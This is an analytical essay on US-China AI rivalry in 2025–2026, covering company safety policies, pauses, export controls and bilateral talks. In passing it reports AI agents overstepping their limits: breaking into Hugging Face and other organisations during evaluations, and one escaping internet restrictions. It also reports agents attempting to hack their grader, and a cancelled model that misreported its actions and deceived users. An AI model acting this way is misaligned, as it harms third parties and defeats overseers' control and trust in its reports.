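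Anthropic responded to R1 by asking for stronger export controls. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, its chief executive, Amodei, called the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", although he thought many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were greatly overstated. In a February interview with ChinaTalk, he discussed how readily DeepSeek's models provided information about biological weapons.

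That same month, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help someone make such weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a Spanish account of Bloomberg's reporting, says that competitors were hurrying out their own models and that Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The delay was short, but Amodei called the decision "painful". He made it about a month after R1, when the pressure to hurry was unusually strong.

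### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

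The reasoning is that one company's safeguards protect people less once a similar system is available without them. The fourth condition stops two companies with this clause from endlessly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But it lets the least careful developer in the world set the minimum for everyone else. Anthropic had added a similar provision to its own policy in 2024.

The clause applies equally to American and foreign rivals, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI was worried about China in particular. OpenAI has not announced using the clause. According to Axios, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules because of an attack by its own agents.

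Anthropic made a bigger change when it dropped its promise to pause training if necessary, in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Infobae, the earlier policy also required Anthropic to weaken a model or postpone its release if the model became dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards and the company could not add them immediately. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

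The most important competitors were probably American. Amodei said in November 2026 that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An American company that paused for four months would therefore fall behind another American company well before a Chinese one caught up. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon peaked in the same week as the new policy, but it was about how the military could use Claude, not when Anthropic would stop training.

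### Models held back

Dropping the pledge to pause did not make Anthropic release everything sooner. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company, quotes Amodei as writing in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By his dates, Anthropic began withholding its best model in the same month that it dropped the pledge.

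When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software faults that defenders needed time to fix their systems before a wider release. The model's ExploitBench score in CAISI's later tests supports that concern. A chip shortage may also have made a limited release easier to accept, because the model cost five times as much per token as Anthropic's Opus models.

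Chinese laboratories cannot easily distil a model that only selected organisations can use, so holding a model back hurts Anthropic's sales more than its technical lead. Anthropic could also go on using Mythos for its own research, so holding back a release doesn't necessarily slow development.

OpenAI went further and dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as part of ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. It confirmed the decision on 28 September and gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become less inclined to avoid work but did not reliably stay within its authorisation or tell users accurately what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than the previous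 version.

Caution also made commercial sense, since few companies would want to buy an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports its actions. OpenAI had new products to sell in the meantime, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The cancellation was still costly, and competition from foreign or domestic rivals does not explain it.

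### Training paused

Most of the pauses in 2026 followed accidents. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, after finding that its own models had broken into three organisations during evaluations.

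OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions. This time it also paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. By then its agents had caused damage well beyond one website. Parrack (2026) says in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Legal liability and public anger may therefore have influenced the decision to pause as much as the safety framework did.

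A perceived lead over China does not easily explain when OpenAI paused training. In July, after Moonshot AI and Alibaba released new models, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". OpenAI paused within a few weeks of that report. CAISI's test results were less alarming, but if fear of China had been decisive, OpenAI probably would not have stopped then.

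On 30 November, OpenAI said that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards, and that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It proposed common capability thresholds that developers could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, they would have to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports.

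OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. The scores are comparable only if developers use the same text, allow for differences in how their models divide it into tokens, and have not trained on it. Outsiders could run this test on Chinese open-weight models themselves, but for closed American models they would need the developer's help. OpenAI has said it will publish its progress on perplexity.

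### Anthropic's November delay

On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no specific incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was inadequate. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt.

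Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the delay. It also points out that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in its stock-market prospectus of 26 October, where it gave protecting its weights from theft as the reason and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The delay is probably real, because a company risks legal trouble if it misleads investors in a prospectus. The fear of theft may partly be a fear of foreign rivals, in which case concern about China or another state would have led Anthropic to slow down.

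Outside evaluators working inside the company could check such claims. Anthropic promised in September to give them roughly the same access as employees, and OpenAI followed. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has fully kept this promise, because each also wants to protect its intellectual property.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the 14-day wait postpones dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, he estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

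WPXI reported that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year's worth of its earlier progress would take six months, so a six-week delay would still leave it well ahead of its old pace.

### What Chinese companies publish and test

Americans discussing AI often assume that Chinese companies will never slow down or do not care about safety. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, describes these assumptions as an important influence on American policy and company strategy. There is some evidence that Chinese companies do care about safety, but much less public evidence about how they decide what to release.

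Chinese companies have several reasons for publishing weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that keeping a technology closed gives only a temporary advantage, while openness wins respect and attracts talented staff. Publishing also helps commercially, because foreign customers who would not send their data to China can run the model themselves, and a company short of chips can let others pay for the computing. According to Stellar Moments, a website that summarises podcasts, Jie Tang, the founder of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), told an industry meeting that Chinese laboratories publish weights and scores that "make ourselves feel good", while the most advanced American models stay closed.

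These motives are mostly competitive, as they were for OpenAI's open-weight models. A company that trails the leader gains users by giving away what the leader sells. That incentive could change if the company catches up, and Alibaba already keeps some of its best models closed.

Chinese developers report some safety tests. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that extra filters made the full service safer. It also found that users could get many more harmful answers by tricking the model, and warned that anyone with the weights could remove its protections with further training. DeepSeek published these results eight months after the weights, so they could not have affected the release.

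Zhipu AI promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework, but had not done so by the end of 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of commitments to test their models and protect them from theft. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025, when it published a framework with Concordia AI that sets limits for hacking, biological risks and loss of control. It tested both Chinese and foreign models against those limits.

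The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI safety, graded companies' practices in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, each got a C+. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got grades in the D range, as did the American companies xAI and Meta. A company's country therefore explains only part of the difference in grades. The grades depend heavily on what a company publishes, so they may be unfair to one that runs tests in private.

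No Chinese case as well documented as that of GPT-6.1 Astra has come to light. DeepSeek did not release R2 as planned, but the known reason is that training on Huawei's chips failed. If a Chinese company quietly withheld a model because it was dangerous, outsiders would probably see only a gap between releases. China requires companies to pass a security assessment, which concentrates on forbidden content, before they offer many AI services to the public at home. The requirement applies only to public services, and foreigners can download published weights and use them without such a service.

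Open weights also limit what a company can do after release. Anthropic can add filters to Claude or suspend an account. Moonshot AI can do the same on its own website, but it has no such control over the copies of Kimi K3 that other people run. A Chinese developer that wanted to copy Anthropic's handling of Mythos would have to decide to do so before publishing the model's weights.

### Slowing down by as much as the lead

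In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry should slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He worried that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

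China limits how far the second of these steps can go. In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei says that slowing down within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian states. If democracies slow down more than that, he expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible through chip controls, better protection against theft and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

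The argument treats the lead as time that American companies can spend on safety. Suppose the lead is L months. If Chinese progress is unaffected, a delay of d months leaves a lead of L − d. But Chinese laboratories also learn from American models. If a delay of one month in America holds them back by a fraction f of a month, the remaining lead is:

L − (1 − f)d

If the United States has a seven-month lead and f is zero, it could slow down by seven months before losing that lead. If f is one half, it could slow down by 14 months. Nobody knows the value of f, and Amodei's other proposals would probably reduce it. Stopping distillation, for example, would slow Chinese laboratories down but also make them less dependent on the pace of American ones.

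Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" to work on safety could greatly reduce the risk, but in November he put the American lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months. The United States could not gain two years by slowing down on its own unless that lead grows or Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. Amodei's proposed law would only require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and most white-collar automation by 3.5 to five months. Those delays fit within the present lead, but Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary and that the United States probably needs an agreement with China to get them.

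Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks a lead in months is the wrong measure. He estimates the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, and one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. He expects the larger laboratory to be only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because researchers cannot divide all their work into parallel experiments. At that speed, even if the American laboratory had used up its lead, it could gain almost 11 months on the Chinese one in a year.

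Parrack also argues that careful development may take no longer overall, since OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed runs, pauses and the cancelled release. His estimate of research speed is rough, and he accepts that a lead is worth little if China can steal the weights. But if he is right, a country can use up its lead on careful development and then regain it, a possibility that Amodei's simple subtraction leaves out.

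Commentators disagreed about whom Anthropic's AI slowdown plan would help. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump against slowing down. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times saw the plan as an attempt to hold China back. The plan would slow American companies and also tighten the restrictions on China, and each commentator was reacting to only one of these parts.

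### No lead is ever enough

When people in Washington told Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could slow down, she asked how big, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from American policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better", so the condition for slowing down might never be met.

Qian thinks that the fear persists because people treat other Chinese strengths as signs of a coming lead in frontier AI. She examines claims about talent, electricity and data, among others:

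- **Talent.** Several prominent researchers have returned to China. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories also pay roughly an eighth as much.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and more power does not make up for missing chips.
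- **Data.** China's large platforms do not share their data with each other, and Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content. American companies also increasingly use their compute for the later stages of training, which need specialised data rather than surveillance records.

She is most convincing on electricity, because the estimates for Huawei's site at Horinger support her argument. Her evidence on talent is weaker. It shows that few researchers return from the United States, but China may not need many to return, since more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked abroad. Her claim that China is always months behind depends on published models.

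Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks a similar question about the lead: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long? Anthropic has not answered it. In February 2026 it made a pause depend on a "significant" lead without giving a number. In a paper that May, it said that safety talks with China were most likely to succeed if the United States had defended its compute advantage, but did not say how large an advantage would be enough. Amodei called for stronger chip controls in January 2025, when DeepSeek seemed close behind, and again in September 2026, when most tests showed a gap of several months.

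The companies' decisions support Qian on this point, but also show that a company can slow down without saying how large a lead would be enough. OpenAI paused twice and Anthropic delayed a training run while both were worried about competitors. Qian's argument applies better to long slowdowns and to laws, which need agreement from people who have not seen a dangerous model misbehave in their own lab.

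The decisions provide less support for Amodei's limit. No known pause came close to using up a six-month lead, so none tested what a company would do at that point. Domestic competition is also likely to end a pause before competition with China does. If the next American company is three months behind Anthropic, a six-week delay in releasing a model uses up almost half of Anthropic's lead at home, but only 12 to 23 percent of a lead of six to 12 months over China. Rules that applied to all American companies would remove much of that domestic disadvantage, even if nobody learned anything new about China.

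## What governments did

President Trump has mostly opposed rules that would bind every American developer, often citing China as the reason. In November 2025 he wrote on Truth Social that unless a single federal standard replaced the states' AI laws, "China will easily catch us in the AI race".

### The race as an argument against rules

The *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 compared AI to the space race. It told federal agencies to consider a US state's AI rules when awarding AI funds, and to limit funding to states whose rules might make that funding less effective. It also called for research on making models easier to understand and control, and for tests of frontier models for national security risks. To address safety, the White House preferred research and testing to legal duties.

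In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a stronger version of this policy, a ten-year ban on states enforcing most AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order that described the United States as racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so the task force has to persuade judges to block them.

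Vice-President JD Vance was more candid about the uncertainty. In May 2025, Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* asked him whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might then be at the mercy of Chinese AI. His answer resembles the trust dilemma in the race models.

Trump's claim about state laws needs more support than Vance's worry about a pause. For Trump's claim to hold, the laws would have to slow American developers by a substantial part of their lead, and the requirements passed so far are much too light to do that.

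### Speed and testing at the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what its users intend.

Hegseth wanted the armed forces to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles, and set up a board that can waive the department's own requirements, but not those set by law. He gave officials 180 days to add permission for "any lawful use" to AI contracts. This demand is central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

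The memo doesn't measure either of the risks it compares. Public evidence about the Chinese military can't be used to measure them either, because the PLA's tenders show what its units want but seldom whether they got it. Thirty days is enough to run benchmarks like CAISI's, but very little time for field trials. A military that hurries to adopt each new model has less time to find faults like those that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

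Less testing also has causes other than fear of China. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, and said this would save money. He also kept a 2023 directive that requires senior officials to review most new weapons that select their own targets.

### Rules adopted anyway

California passed a law on frontier AI in September 2025, two months after the *Action Plan*. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

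Neither law makes developers wait for official approval before a release. A two-week delay for paperwork would use up 6 to 8 percent of a six-to-eight-month lead, and staff can do much of the paperwork while the model is still training. The laws may affect American companies more than Chinese ones, though, because the threshold is so high. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of the threshold amount.

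The US government also kept testing models before release after the change of president. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give CAISI's predecessor access to new models, and CAISI's scores for Claude Mythos Preview show that it still tests models most customers can't use. The companies take part voluntarily. Rivalry with China may have helped CAISI, since the administration also wants it to measure Chinese models.

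On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The accord could ease the domestic competition that makes a company reluctant to act alone, because its main rivals have made the same promises. But there are no penalties, so a company under pressure could still break its promises.

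Trump uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, including systems far weaker than the superintelligence that researchers discuss. He signed an order the same day to replace the older term, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

Some members of Congress want to go much further. In November the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from Voice of America (VOA), the US government's international broadcaster. The Republicans lost control of Congress in that month's midterm elections, so Trump may find it harder to get a law that overrides the states.

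### What Americans tell pollsters

In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,040 Americans to choose between "a careful controlled approach" and "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans chose the careful approach.

That wording favoured caution, because it described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Another question mentioned China directly. Half of the voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country, through safety restrictions and tough testing requirements, from building a powerful AI system, while 23 percent wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China.

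Gallup asked a more neutrally worded question in the spring of 2025, when it surveyed 3,128 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that focuses on competition with China. The question was whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed.

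Neither poll included a question about Vance's problem. Someone could support slower development assuming the United States would stay ahead, but oppose it if China would overtake. A better question would specify a delay, such as six months, and mention that China might use it to catch up. These polls show that most Americans accept slower development for the sake of safety, but not how much of the lead they would give up.

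### China's fear of dependence

Chinese leaders have worried about falling behind for longer than American ones. In its 2017 plan, the State Council wrote that China trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China had to face up to the gap and redouble its efforts. Only three months earlier, DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed Washington about China's progress.

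Xi's remedy was self-reliance, so he called for China to master advanced chips and basic software and to build an AI system it could control from the hardware up. He has said he worries that a supplier could cut China off, and export controls have given him good reason to. American officials, by contrast, mostly fear that China will overtake the United States.

In the same speech he also described the risks of AI as unprecedented and asked for laws, risk warnings and emergency response systems. A Chinese standards committee had gone further in September 2024, warning in a safety framework that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. The framework is only guidance, but since September 2025 China's binding rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

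China has softened its rules too. A draft regulation of April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, published three months later, required them only to take effective measures to improve its accuracy. The government also put a general AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. Officials spoke of supporting innovation. Competition with the United States is a plausible motive, but the published texts don't prove it.

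Open models fit China's aim of self-reliance. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 encourages universities to give students credit for open-source work, and calls for Chinese open-source projects with international influence. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share China's technology. The offer also serves Chinese interests, because foreign developers who build on Chinese models depend less on American ones.

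Chinese leaders express a similar fear in their documents, but they use it mainly to argue for domestic chips and state support. They write for an audience that already expects regulation, and the Party doesn't publish its internal debates, so these documents are a poor guide to what Xi would do if China were about to take the lead.

### From a nuclear promise to the Super Intelligence Dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. They probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. The agreement did not provide for inspections.

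Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. The White House's list of results from the first meeting, in Beijing in May, covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI (*President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026)). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. The timing suggests that accidents did more than any estimate of the capability gap to bring AI into the negotiations, though neither government has said so.

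Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ in small ways:

| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
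| Purpose | Views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump said that Xi seemed to like the new term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using "artificial intelligence". China's list of results also included a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)).

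The two governments disagree more seriously about regulation. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). But China already has binding AI rules, and three days after the visit its foreign ministry said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In November Trump told an international summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". That same week he reportedly said he and Xi both wanted regulations (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). He may have meant national rules, but he has not proposed any that would bind American developers.

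### What followed in November

Bessent gave more detail on the plans in a speech in early November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Treasury, which leads the dialogue with China, had written the rule with the National Security Council. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

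Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in several ways that don't mean the same thing. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the last might not.

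No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA. The closest Chinese wording, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is Xi's more general call for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The nuclear promise of 2024 is therefore better documented than the broader military one.

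It is also unclear whether the separate round of AI talks planned for November took place. By early December neither government had clearly announced it, although the leaders' conversation may have taken its place. Other parts of the relationship were easier to follow. For example, China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that a working group on farm trade had met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

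### Promises without verification

None of the public commitments includes verification. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The military promise would be very hard to check even with inspectors, because an officer is "involved" whether they study an AI system's advice for an hour or approve it in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

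The incident channel needs less verification to be useful, but it does need information. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, who also took part in the DigiChina forum, said a warning might be issued if, for example, an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites in the other country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In mid-November the two governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

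A simple calculation shows what a warning could do. Suppose American AI agents damage a Chinese hospital's network, and Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the attack was deliberate. Suppose also that Washington would send a warning after 90 percent of accidents, and would send a false one to cover 30 percent of deliberate attacks. If a warning arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to 25 percent:

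(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

If no warning arrives, the chance rises to 88 percent. A channel can therefore make things worse when a government is slow to learn what its own companies' systems have done. The Hugging Face attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. If the American government depended on OpenAI for this information, it could not have warned anyone before then.

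California gives AI developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Since November 2025 China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report major cybersecurity incidents within an hour, but that rule was not written for AI agents that misbehave abroad. To warn Beijing within hours, Washington would need a national rule with a shorter deadline, and the administration has resisted binding requirements of that kind.

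Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can manage for now. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still expects talks to help each government understand the risks. Talks could also help each side learn more about the other's safety practices, but nothing announced so far would show either government how capable the other's unpublished models are.

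### Russia's absence

Russia has no part in the dialogue or the incident channel. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three leaders issued a declaration on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear risks. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, and the declaration does not mention AI (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)). Putin said that it did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

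Leaving Russia out of talks about frontier models makes sense because it has none, but there is less reason to exclude it from talks about military AI, which it already uses in Ukraine. In December 2024 Russia was also one of three countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 supported. But including Russia might have changed little. Bessent's narrowest wording would probably have allowed the drone strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, since one drone is hardly a major military operation and, by Ukraine's account, a person had chosen the petrol station as the target.
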